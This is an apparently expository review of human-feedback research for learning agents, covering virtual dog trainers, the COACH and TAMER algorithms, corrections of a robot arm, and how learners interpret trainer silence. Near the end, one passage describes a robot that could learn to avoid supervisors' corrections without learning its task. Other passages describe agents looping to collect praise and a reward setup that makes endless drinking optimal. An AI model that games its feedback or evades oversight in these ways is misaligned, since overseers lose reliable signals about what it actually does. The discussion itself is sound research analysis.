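The 2015 report acknowledges that the two hypotheses make different predictions only if the learner gives enough weight to future reward. The action-signaling formula for a single tile shows why. Suppose the learner starts by treating every policy as equally likely. Each response *f* to a move multiplies the odds that the move is correct by *e*^(2*f*), so several responses multiply them by *e* raised to twice their sum. The learner can therefore pick the move with the highest total feedback on that tile without considering what the teacher meant.

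Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* that action-signaling is in effect a form of Q-learning (a standard method for maximizing reward) that ignores future rewards. So a dog that treats praise as a reward but considers only the immediate reward could learn from the same feedback as a dog that understands praise as a message.

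Ho and colleagues can reply that most participants thought a dog would put up with two scoldings for four praises, which suggests that participants thought the dog cared somewhat about the future. But someone can believe that a dog would accept that trade without expecting it to plan a six-step walk to get the praise.

Chuang and colleagues, whose team included two people who co-wrote the 2019 paper, then tested what kind of learner people teach best. They had 749 people train dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right end. The dog had to learn to head for the door from every tile, but it started right beside the door, so the teacher first had to drive it away and then teach it to come back.

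| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Reward maximizer, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
| Reward maximizer, γ = 0.1 | 47% |
| Reward maximizer, γ = 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Reward maximizer, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Action-signaling, adds up feedback | 30–33% |
| Action-signaling, averages feedback | 26–27% |

The ranges cover two conditions. In one, people could see how a response would change the dog's preferences before giving it, but this made no detectable difference to their success.

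People did best with the reward-maximizing dog with no foresight (γ = 0) and clearly worse with the action-signaling dogs, but this doesn't show that people prefer reward to communication. The averaging dog also ignores the future, and it differs from the γ = 0 dog only in how quickly new feedback replaces old. A teacher who has just punished a dog for approaching the door needs it to forget the punishment quickly, but the averaging dog retains all past feedback. The task also forces people to punish moves they ultimately want, so it is a poor setting for sending honest messages.

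There is good evidence that people fail to plan ahead even when they know the learner will maximize reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write rewards for a simple simulated agent. The agent's goal was to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Of these experts, 83 percent chose rewards by ranking how good each state was, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards would add up over time. The rewards written by 53 percent of them failed to encode the task, including one set that made it best for the agent to stand at the water and drink forever.

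These experts knew that the agent would add up the numbers and were not sending it messages, but they still made much the same mistake as the dog trainers. A positive cycle on its own is therefore weak evidence of communication.

Experiment 3 is harder to explain in this way, because its participants could watch the dog walk the loop and did not need to foresee it. But they had to work out why the dog was walking it, from at most 100 moves and without knowing how it learned. A person who thinks the dog is confused will naturally keep praising its correct steps. The experiment shows that people don't readily switch to designing incentives for a far-sighted learner, but it doesn't show whether they see their praise as a message or as an immediate treat.

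### Tests that do not need a loop

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) suggests another way to tell the hypotheses apart, by asking what should happen when praise stops. In its example, a mother encourages a toddler who is trying to open a box, then leaves. If the encouragement were only a reward, the child should lose interest once it ended. But if she took it as a sign that she was on the right track, she would still have a reason to continue.

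By this standard, Experiment 2b fits neither hypothesis well. After seven perfect days, people could see that the dog knew the route, so a teacher who only wanted to inform it had no reason to keep saying "good dog". A teacher who wanted to reward it could have waited until it reached the house. Participants may have thought that the dog needed reminding or encouragement, which neither formula includes.

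Other studies support the view that feedback is communication, and their results don't depend on anyone's ability to plan. In *Punishment* (2020), Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that sends a message without causing the offender any loss to work as well as one that causes a loss. That is hard to explain if punishment works only by being unpleasant.

In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, Sarin and Cushman (2023) returned to scripted learners. They had 243 people guide a learner toward one valuable object among 64 that varied in six features, such as shape and color. Every learner made the same first three choices, getting nothing right, then the correct shape, then the correct shape and color. On the fourth turn, each learner chose an object with a different pair of correct features. One kept the shape and added a new correct feature, another kept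 the color and added a new correct feature, and the last dropped both and found two new correct ones.

The three choices were equally close to the target and worth the same number of points, so a teacher who rewarded the choice itself should have rated them equally. On a scale from −2 to 2, the ratings averaged −0.27 for keeping the shape, −0.93 for keeping the color and −1.32 for keeping neither. Sarin and Cushman concluded that teachers use feedback to establish common ground with the learner before adding anything new.

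People seem to have been responding to what they thought the learner already knew. A simpler explanation is that they punish a learner for losing features it had already found. This would account for the lowest score but not for the gap between the other two, since each of those learners lost one feature and gained one. Those two cases differed because the learner had chosen the correct shape twice before and the correct color only once.

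## The same step judged after three different histories

Sarin and Cushman's teachers gave different ratings to choices that were worth the same number of points, depending on what the learner had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues had earlier looked for a similar effect with a simpler script. Three groups of people watched a virtual dog, which behaved differently for each group and then took the same step for all three. The researchers compared the groups' ratings of that step.

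### Three routes to the yellow tile

The participants, recruited on Amazon's website for small paid tasks, had to train the dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green. An "alright" dog went left, then up, then on to the yellow tile, avoiding the green but taking longer than necessary. A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided the green.

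Each participant watched one dog make the trip three times from the same starting tile and rated every step on a slider like the one in Ho and colleagues' experiments, but running from −50 to 50. The ratings had no effect on the dog. On the first two trips, the dog took the bad route for one group, the alright route for another and the good route for the third. On the last trip, every dog took the alright route. MacGlashan and colleagues called these conditions improving, steady and degrading, and compared how the three groups rated the first step of the last trip.

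In the feedback model P(*f* | *s*, *a*, *g*, π), the situation *s*, the action *a* and the assigned goal *g* were the same for everyone. Only the participants' impression of the policy π differed. If people judged only the step itself, the three groups should have given similar ratings. Fatigue could not easily explain a difference, because every group rated the step at the same point in a short session.

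| | Improving | Steady | Degrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two trips | Bad | Alright | Good |
| Mean rating of the step | 9.8 | −18.3 | −10.8 |
| Median | 24 | −23.5 | −18.0 |
| Standard deviation | 22.2 | 24.6 | 20.7 |
| Test against zero | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 |

The last row shows Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether ratings fall mainly on one side of zero. The improving group also differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both, after correction for multiple comparisons), while the steady and degrading groups did not differ detectably from each other.

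This is good evidence that history affected the ratings. The evidence that people praised the improving dog is weaker, because that test was one-sided and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The group was also divided. Half of its members gave the step 24 or more, but the mean was only 9.8, so the other half must have averaged about −4 or lower. Some people apparently scolded the dog for taking a detour even though it had stopped walking on the green.

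MacGlashan and colleagues do not give the number of participants in either the published paper or an earlier version, but the test results allow a rough estimate. Z divided by the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is close to the square root of the group size, which gives groups of about 15, 18 and 20 people, or about 50 in all.

### Comparing the ratings with the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues define the advantage, which they think feedback follows, as

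A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Here V(*s*) is the expected total discounted reward from situation *s* if the agent follows its current policy. Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected total if the agent first takes action *a* and then follows that policy.

To work out the advantage of the step left, suppose the good route is worth 8 points, the alright route 6 and the bad route 0. Suppose also that any dog that steps left then completes the alright route, so Q is 6 in every condition.

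| | Improving | Steady | Degrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q: step left, then finish the alright route | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| V: the dog's usual route | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Advantage | +6 | 0 | −2 |
| Mean rating | +9.8 | −18.3 | −10.8 |

Points and slider units are on different scales, so only the signs and the order are comparable. The formula gets the signs right for the improving and degrading dogs but not for the steady one. The steady dog always steps left, so another left step is no better or worse than its usual behavior, and the advantage is zero whatever the routes are worth. Yet the people who rated this dog gave the lowest ratings, and their result had the strongest statistical evidence of a difference from zero.

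The formula could still fit the results if participants compared the step with what they expected, though nobody measured their expectations. They had already corrected the steady dog on two trips and may have expected it to do better by the third. If they expected it to take the good route, the step was worth −2 to them, the same as for the degrading dog.

People may also have combined two judgments, scolding the dog for a wrong step but giving it credit if the step was an improvement. The second experiment with Ho and colleagues' scripted dogs favors this explanation, because people kept praising correct steps after seven perfect days, when they had good reason to expect them. That dog and the steady one were both repeating their earlier behavior, so the advantage was zero in both cases, but people praised the dog that was right and scolded the one that was wrong.

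MacGlashan and colleagues also argue that the advantage matches strategies from behavior analysis, the study of how to train animals and people. Its textbooks recommend praising a good action less as the learner adopts it, responding more strongly to bigger changes, and rewarding a mediocre action while it is still an improvement but punishing it later. This is a reason to build learners that can cope with such feedback, but it does not show that untrained people teach this way.

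### An algorithm built on the advantage

In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the part of the program that holds the policy, and the critic estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. MacGlashan and colleagues gave the critic's job to the human trainer. Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), adjusts the numbers θ that determine the policy after each action:

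Δθ = α × *f* × ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

Here α is the learning rate, *f* is the feedback, and the gradient ∇π(*s*, *a*) describes how the probability of the action changes with θ. Praise makes the action more likely and scolding less. Dividing by π(*s*, *a*) compensates for the agent getting more feedback on actions it is more likely to take.

Suppose a dog at the starting tile steps left 80 percent of the time and otherwise takes the good route. Let θ be its preference for stepping left. The values of the two routes are still 6 and 8, so V is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4. With the standard formula for turning preferences into probabilities, ∇π/π is 0.2 for the step left and −0.8 for the other step.

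| | Step left | Good route |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| ∇π/π | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Feedback equal to the advantage | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Average effect on θ (product of the above) | −0.064 | −0.256 |
| Feedback 5 points lower | −5.4 | −3.4 |
| Average effect on θ | −0.864 | +0.544 |

With advantage feedback, the effects add up to −0.32 (times α), so the dog gradually stops stepping left. A trainer who scores every action 5 points lower never praises the dog, but still teaches it the good route on average. The extra scolding leaves the total unchanged because it pushes θ down after one action and up after the other.

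The same cancellation explains why COACH converges. By the policy gradient theorem, the policy improves fastest in the direction of the sum of ∇π × Q over the actions, weighted by how often the agent visits each situation. COACH's average adjustment points in this direction if the feedback equals Q minus an amount that is the same for every action in that situation. The advantage meets this condition because V does not depend on the action. COACH then keeps improving the policy until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change would help.

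The low ratings of the steady dog might therefore not harm COACH, which would learn the same policy if those participants would have marked down every step from the starting tile by the same amount. We can't know from this experiment whether they would have, because it measured ratings for only one action on the last trip. A better test of the formula would have dogs with the same history take different steps.

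### Feedback that does not match the algorithm

TAMER, an earlier algorithm by Knox and Stone, learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each situation and then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls this a policy-independent model, because TAMER assumes that the feedback for an action does not depend on how the agent currently behaves.

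TAMER can learn the wrong lesson from praise that fades as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward.

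Suppose TAMER predicted feedback of 8 for staying and 4 for driving. If a single reward of 1 for staying moves that prediction 60 percent of the way toward 1, it falls to 3.8, and driving now has the higher prediction. COACH does not have this problem, since any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the algorithms in a simulated grid, where the agent had to walk around a row of bad cells to reach a goal. One of the algorithms was Q-learning, which treats feedback as a reward to maximize over time. A program acted as the trainer and gave one of three kinds of feedback. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

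| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on bad cells | Learned well | Could fail | Poor at first; reasonable once feedback also affected earlier actions |
| Correctness: the same, plus +1 for each correct action | Failed by going in loops | Best | Nearly as good |
| Advantage under the current policy | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

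COACH handled the widest range of feedback, but its clearest win came when the program calculated the exact advantage from the agent's policy, which no human trainer can see. The TAMER result also needs some caution because the simulated version, as printed in the paper, adds each response to a running total instead of comparing it with a prediction. It therefore could not have unlearned a rewarded action as the TurtleBot did, so its failures must have had a different cause.

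In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found a further weakness in COACH. The policy gradient theorem gives less weight to later steps when future rewards count for less, but COACH weights all steps equally. With reward or correctness feedback, it can therefore settle on a policy that overvalues later rewards. In their example, going left earns 4 points and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only if a reward one step later keeps more than 60 percent of its value, but COACH behaves as if later rewards kept their full value.

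Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the adjustment at step *t* by γ*ᵗ*, where γ is the discount factor. Shah and colleagues present proofs that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. For reward and advantage feedback, it converges to a local optimum or a saddle point (a flat spot that is not a peak). For correctness feedback, they show that the final policy is good if E-COACH gets close to a policy that earns the most praise. This assumes more than convergence to a local optimum, which may be far from the best policy.

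The two papers seem to disagree about Q-learning with correctness feedback. Shah and colleagues argue that it should learn the right policy, since a learner that is always correct collects the most praise. But they add up praise over an endless run, and in MacGlashan and colleagues' grid the praise stops when the agent reaches the goal. With the discount factor used there, 0.99, alternating between a correct step and a step back earns about 50 points, while going straight to the goal earns about 12. Ho and colleagues found the same loops in people's feedback to virtual dogs.

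COACH also worked on the TurtleBot, which learned five behaviors in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. A co-author trained the robot and deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed to support, so the result shows what the algorithm can do with a skilled teacher but is little evidence of how most people teach.

A later paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019), treats the advantage reading as more settled than the experiment warrants. It extended COACH to neural networks and trained agents in Minecraft from screen images in 10 to 15 minutes. It describes human feedback as an "unbiased estimate of the advantage function", but its trainers could give only −1, 0 or 1, which indicates at most the sign of the advantage. An algorithm can succeed with such feedback even if people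 are not estimating the advantage, just as COACH learned from correctness feedback in the simulation. *GUIDE*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, returns to treating feedback as reward and uses continuous human feedback to speed up an agent's learning.

### What the instructions gave away

The instructions in the dog experiment said that earlier training had made the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and participants saw examples of all three before they began. The paper is unclear about whether they knew which kind of dog they had.

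If they knew, the label may explain much of the effect. Someone with a supposedly bad dog might be generous about any step that avoided the green, and the two bad trips may have added little. If they did not know, the examples still gave them a three-point scale for placing the dog and made it easy to notice when it moved up or down. They may also have guessed that the experimenters were interested in the change.

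A label could affect feedback by changing what a participant thinks the dog usually does, and the feedback would then still depend on the policy as the participant imagined it. But people training a robot at home don't get labels or examples of better and worse robots. To test whether watching the dog is enough, an experimenter could leave out the labels and examples, or give some dogs a label that contradicts their behavior.

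Instructions don't always change feedback. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox and colleagues varied whether trainers thought of themselves as teaching the agent. To their surprise, this made little difference to how often people gave feedback or what agents learned from it. This is somewhat reassuring, but a description of the dog's ability is much more directly relevant to rating a step than a description of the trainer's role.

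### Do people notice that the policy has changed?

In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008) had participants talk to a robot dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. Participants varied what they said depending on how well the robot had done before. Kim and colleagues concluded that learning algorithms should not assume that the reward for an action stays the same over time or is independent of what came before.

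The paper describes the interactions as unscripted. This could mean only that people could say whatever they liked, so the robot's choices may still have been planned in advance. If the robot's success varied over time or with what people told it, the effect of history would be harder to separate from boredom or from the participants' teaching styles. The finding therefore supports the dog experiment, but without the same control.

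Kim and colleagues also found that people did not wait for the robot dinosaur to finish acting before they spoke. They distinguish direction, spoken before an action, from guidance, spoken while the robot is showing what it intends to do, and feedback, spoken afterwards. COACH can misapply guidance because it allows for human reaction time by applying each response to something the agent did a fraction of a second earlier. If someone says "no" as the dinosaur leans toward the wrong building, the word refers to what it is about to do.

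A trainer also has to notice when the agent gets worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people who corrected an agent in a grid of colored balls and lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software proposed replacing the agent's policy with whichever pre-trained policy agreed best with the corrections so far. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. The instructions warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

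One group watched the old and new policies on the board where they had just corrected the agent. Another group watched them on a board chosen because the policies' scores differed most there. When the new policy was worse on average across 18 test boards, the first group chose correctly only 42.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for the second. Solomon and colleagues attribute the errors partly to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. But the first group may also have judged what they saw correctly, because a policy can improve on one board and get worse on most others. The first group still rated their demonstrations higher than the second group rated theirs for showing how feedback had changed the agent.

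MacGlashan and colleagues' dog always started from the same tile, so trainers could see everything that mattered about its behavior in two trips. A trainer of a more capable agent sees only a sample of its behavior. If they overestimate how well it usually does, they may judge all its actions too harshly, which COACH can tolerate. A mistake about what the agent will do next is more serious, because it can change which action looks better. Stepping left is worth 6 points only if the dog then goes around the green. A trainer who wrongly believes the dog has learned to do this will praise a step that leads it straight back onto the green, and COACH will make that step more likely.

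## A robot arm that people could correct or leave alone

MacGlashan and colleagues' participants had to rate every step. Someone supervising a working robot will mostly leave it alone and step in when something seems to be going wrong, so a robot that learns from supervision has to interpret both the corrections and the long stretches without them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied both in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, using a real robot arm that followed a script.

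### Sixty-four placements

Sixty people from a university community each watched the arm put 64 colored shapes into holes. Each shape belonged in a hole of its own color. Participants could grab the arm at any time and push it somewhere else. The arm yielded, and when they let go, it planned a new path to the nearest target. Wang and colleagues told participants that the robot was learning from them and that successful placements would increase their pay. In fact, the arm followed fixed waypoints, and everyone received the full bonus.

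The robot was competent for half of the participants, with 75 percent of its placements (48 of 64) planned as successes, and incompetent for the other half, with 25 percent (16 of 64). Half of the planned failures went to a hole of the wrong color, and the other half missed the holes and landed near the right one. The arm also moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path, legible motion exaggerated the path so that an observer could tell early where the arm was going, and illegible motion first headed toward holes the arm did not intend to use. Each of the six combinations had ten participants.

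Algorithms that learn from corrections usually assume that people intervene only when the robot is about to make a serious mistake, that they can tell when a correction is needed, and that they weigh precision against physical effort. Wang and colleagues thought the robot's record would make the first two assumptions fail. They expected people to trust the competent robot, and so to correct it later, miss more of its failures and interfere less with its good placements, but they reported the opposite in all three cases.

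### Earlier corrections for the better robot

Wang and colleagues measured how serious an error had become by estimating which goals the arm's motion suggested at the moment of correction and calculating how far this estimate diverged from the correct goal. They also recorded how many seconds had passed and how much of the planned path remained. The last column of the table gives each difference in standard deviations, calculated from the published means and spreads.

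| Measure at first correction | Motion | Incompetent robot | Competent robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the correct goal | Legible | 0.0075 | 0.0047 | 0.33 |
| | Predictable | 0.0078 | 0.0051 | 0.32 |
| Seconds elapsed | Legible | 14.8 | 13.6 | 0.47 |
| | Predictable | 14.3 | 13.5 | 0.43 |
| Share of path remaining | Legible | 4.4% | 16.1% | 0.75 |
| | Predictable | 4.6% | 14.2% | 0.78 |

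All six differences were significant (p < 0.01). But the tests treated 1,950 corrections as independent when they came from only 60 people, each with their own habits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the evidence. They found no support for their prediction that legible motion would lead people to correct the robot earlier.

### Corrections withheld and corrections not needed

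The more surprising result was that people seemed to withhold needed corrections from the incompetent robot and give unneeded ones to the competent robot. According to the paper, they left 11.3 percent of the incompetent robot's planned failures uncorrected, compared with 2.8 percent of the competent robot's (p < 0.0001, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations). They corrected 9.8 percent of the competent robot's planned successes, compared with 2.0 percent of the incompetent robot's (p = 0.017, 0.6 standard deviations). Legibility made no detectable difference.

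These percentages cannot all be right. The incompetent robot had 48 planned failures. If people missed 11.3 percent of them, they left 5.4 failures uncorrected, along with at most 16 successes, so about a quarter of the uncorrected placements should have been failures. The paper reports 4.1 percent. The published rates also imply about 1,290 corrections of the incompetent robot, but the appendix lists 1,411.

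The numbers do fit if the labels were switched. Then 4.1 percent would be the share of failures that people missed, and 11.3 percent would be the share of uncorrected placements that were failures. The 2.0 percent would be the share of corrections that were unneeded, not the share of successes that people corrected. On this reading, people corrected the incompetent robot about 1,410 times, almost exactly the number listed.

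| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures left uncorrected, as published | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes corrected, as published | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures left uncorrected, labels switched | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Successes corrected, labels switched | 6.3% | 6.5% |

The last row comes from the listed number of corrections. It is also consistent with the paper's report that one error rate, supposedly the share of corrections that were unneeded, did not differ significantly between the robots.

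With the labels switched, people missed more of the competent robot's failures, as Wang and colleagues had originally predicted (p = 0.022), and interfered with good placements about equally often for both robots. The difference in misses nearly disappears without the first eight trials, at 3.1 and 4.0 percent. Only the raw data can settle this, and until someone checks them, the claim that people withhold corrections from bad robots is not safe to rely on. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, a later paper from the same laboratory (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), summarizes the experiment as showing that people corrected competent robots earlier and sometimes unnecessarily, and does not mention the withheld corrections.

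### Why wait to correct a bad robot?

The timing result does not depend on those labels, but part of it may come from averaging needed and unneeded corrections together. By the counts above, about 17 percent of the competent robot's corrections were unneeded, compared with 2 percent of the incompetent robot's. An arm interrupted on its way to the right hole has diverged very little from the correct goal, so unneeded corrections lower the competent robot's average divergence. Comparing only the planned failures would remove this problem.

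People may also have resigned themselves to the incompetent robot's failures, or grown tired, since they pushed it an average of 47 times, compared with 18 for the competent one. Either explanation predicts more misses as the session goes on, but participants missed fewer corrections in the second half than in the first (p = 0.0095). Misses fell for both robots, regardless of which label belongs to which robot. This is good evidence against resignation but weaker evidence against fatigue, because a tired person might still correct every failure but do it later, and Wang and colleagues did not report whether the timing of corrections changed over the session.

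Wang and colleagues favor the explanation that people's expectations change. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but are more lenient with an incompetent one and wait until it is clearly about to fail. This is plausible, but expectations can also have the opposite effect. *MILE* (2025), by Korkmaz and Bıyık, models a supervisor who has to intervene before seeing what the robot does, and so relies on a prediction of its next action. A supervisor who predicts failure should step in sooner, so low expectations delay a correction only if they also lower the standard the person applies.

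*MILE* also includes the effort of intervening, which suggests a simpler explanation for the delay. Someone who expects to correct three placements out of four can let the arm carry the shape almost to the board and then push it the last few centimeters. Waiting does no harm if the person can still stop the arm in time, and it saves a long push. People corrected the incompetent robot with only about 4 percent of its path remaining, which fits this strategy as well as it fits the idea that they were giving the robot the benefit of the doubt.

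A different script could separate some of these explanations. In the robot arm study, the two groups saw different mixtures of success and failure throughout, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues gave their groups different histories and then the same step to judge. An experimenter could show one group 48 mostly good placements and the other 48 mostly bad ones, then show both groups the same 16. The arm could also undo its own failures among the first 48, so that nobody had to push it. This would separate the effect of history from that of fatigue.

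Other experiments suggest that people respond more to how a motion develops than to any single bad action. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald trained a program on 7,435 placements by 120 people to predict when a correction would come. A model that used several features of the motion, such as its direction and smoothness, did better than one that used only the path's efficiency. Many people waited until the very end to step in. When they stepped in earlier, the timing helped to predict where they were about to move the arm, but it did not improve predictions made after they had let go, since they usually let go close to the goal.

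Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated robot that really was learning. The robot's individual actions were about equally good just before an intervention and at other times. What differed was progress, which had typically stalled or reversed. Their model therefore compares the value of the robot's situation now with its value *k* steps ago:

V(*s*ₜ) − V(*s*ₜ₋ₖ) < δ

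The simulated person intervenes with one probability if the gain is below the threshold δ and with another if it is not. Teegavarapu and colleagues used this model to rank six learning algorithms, and the ranking matched the one from tests with eight real people. The test was small, but the result counts against the assumption that a correction marks the action just before it as wrong.

People's experience also affects when they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot waited for obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, while experts gave it more time and intervened when they detected inefficiency or failure. A novice who doesn't intervene may simply not have noticed a problem.

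### Effort and precision

To test the third assumption, Wang and colleagues compared the force people applied over a correction with how accurately they positioned the arm. If people gain precision by making more effort, the two should rise together. The correlations were positive in all six conditions but ranged only from 0.01 to 0.18. Even at 0.18, effort accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in how corrections rank by precision.

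The relationship was weaker when the incompetent robot moved legibly than when it moved predictably (0.01 versus 0.18, p = 0.0075). That was one of 11 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would raise the p-value to about 0.08. The data are compatible with the assumed trade-off, but a robot would learn very little by treating a hard push as a sign of a precise correction.

### When silence means yes and when it means no

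A robot arm that nobody touches might conclude that it is doing well. A dog whose trainer gives treats for good behavior should conclude the opposite when no treat arrives. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, express the difference with two probabilities. A trainer who judges an action correct stays silent with probability μ₊, and a trainer who judges it incorrect stays silent with probability μ₋. The trainer misjudges the action with probability ε. The chance of silence is therefore

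after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − 2ε)(μ₊ − μ₋). So if the trainer judges better than chance, silence is evidence of approval when μ₊ is larger and of disapproval when μ₋ is larger.

Suppose a dog doesn't know which of four moves is right, so each has a 25 percent chance. It tries one, and the trainer, who misjudges 5 percent of moves, does nothing.

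| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence after a correct move | Silence after a wrong move | Chance the move was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 5% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 67% |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 25% |

The same silence makes the move almost certainly wrong, probably right, or no more likely than before.

Loftin and colleagues studied people training a virtual dog to chase rats approaching from the four edges of a screen. The dog was learning rather than following a script, but the experimenters knew the correct direction each time, so they could count how often people stayed silent after right and wrong moves. In two studies with volunteers, some recruited from dog-training groups, people mostly rewarded the dog in 125 training sessions, both rewarded and punished it in 93, mostly punished it in six, and rarely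 responded at all in three. Paid online workers training the same dog used both reward and punishment in 85 percent of sessions. Silence therefore often meant disapproval and hardly ever approval.

Dogs that learn soon make few wrong moves, so the estimates of μ₋ are less reliable than they would be with a scripted dog. In the first volunteer study, people switched from mostly rewarding to both rewarding and punishing in about 7 percent of sessions, perhaps because the dog had improved.

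The learner can also estimate a trainer's habits. Once it has learned the right move for some rats from the reward and punishment buttons, it can check whether the trainer tends to stay silent after right or wrong moves there, and use that to interpret silence elsewhere. This works because the buttons have a known meaning. The robot at the fork had no signal like that. In the second volunteer study, dogs that did this learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for dogs that ignored silence. Guessing the habit wrongly is worse than ignoring it. With simulated trainers who mostly rewarded, a learner that took silence as approval failed to learn in most runs.

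### Telling people what silence will mean

A designer could try to settle the question by giving people instructions. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people judged recorded games of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. They pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one, and on average they pressed neither for 30 percent of the actions.

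At first, participants judged the games without instructions about silence. Then half were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. They judged the same games again, mirrored to look new. Cederborg and colleagues used each set of judgments to guide a learning program and compared its average scores over 1,000 games.

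| Source of judgments | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knew one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told silence means no mistake | 447 | 371 |
| People told silence means room for improvement | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence would count as approval made their judgments less useful. The instructions asked them to press "correct" only when they were sure an action was the best one, so they may have held back many presses that would have helped the learner. People's feedback worked better than the program's because the program marked good moves as bad whenever those moves departed from its strategy, which shows that a label can be too narrow even when its meaning is known.

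Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the learner interpreted silence. It did best when it took silence as approval, even with people who had been told that silence would mean the opposite. As Cederborg and colleagues recognize, this may be only because most of the recorded actions were good, and not because people naturally stay silent when they approve. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, fairly well, and a learner that ignored the participants and marked every action as good did better than one that marked every action as bad. Recordings with equal numbers of good and bad actions would be a fairer test.

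The robot arm's supervisors could correct it but not praise it, so they resembled trainers who only punish, and their silence was evidence of success. With the labels switched, silence multiplied the odds that a placement was good by about 23 for the incompetent robot and 13 for the competent one. Yet about 12 percent of the incompetent robot's uncorrected placements were failures, compared with 2 or 3 percent of the competent robot's, because the incompetent robot failed much more often to begin with. Wang and colleagues advise designers to rely less on silence when the robot is competent. These figures support that advice in terms of how informative each silence is, but an incompetent robot that copied its uncorrected placements would pick up more mistakes than a competent one.

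Such a robot could also learn to avoid corrections without learning the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats the absence of corrections as a constraint that more than one policy may satisfy. If supervisors overlook shapes that land just beside the hole, a robot that always puts them there will be left alone as often as one that puts them in the hole.

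## Faces of people paid by the agent's score

A person supervising a robot may frown at it without intervening. Cui and colleagues wanted agents to learn from such implicit reactions, which people produce without meaning to teach. In their EMPATHIC study, 17 people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi win and lose money for them while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers told participants that they were recording reactions for research, but didn't say how they would use them.

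### Turning earnings into labels

The taxi drove around an eight-by-eight grid. It earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants began with $12 in poker chips, spent $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and exchanged their remaining chips for a gift card at the end. They also chose which vehicle to lease, but this changed only its appearance. Cui and colleagues guessed that the chips and the choice would make people care more about the result, but did not test this.

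After each pickup or crash, the taxi chose at random whether to head for a passenger, a roadblock or a parked car, and then took a nearly direct route. At every step it also had a 10 percent chance of choosing again. Participants therefore saw the taxi drive purposefully, often toward something that would cost them money. Its occasional changes of course were intended to surprise them. A passenger was worth 6, a roadblock −1 and a parked car −5, so a taxi that reached all three equally often would have earned nothing.

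The payment gave participants a reason to want the agent to reach passengers and avoid parked cars. The researchers could therefore label the recording of a face around each event +6, −1 or −5 without deciding in advance what a frown means. Vernon Smith's account of induced value implies that payment supports the order of these labels better than the distances between them, but the study's main test required only the order.

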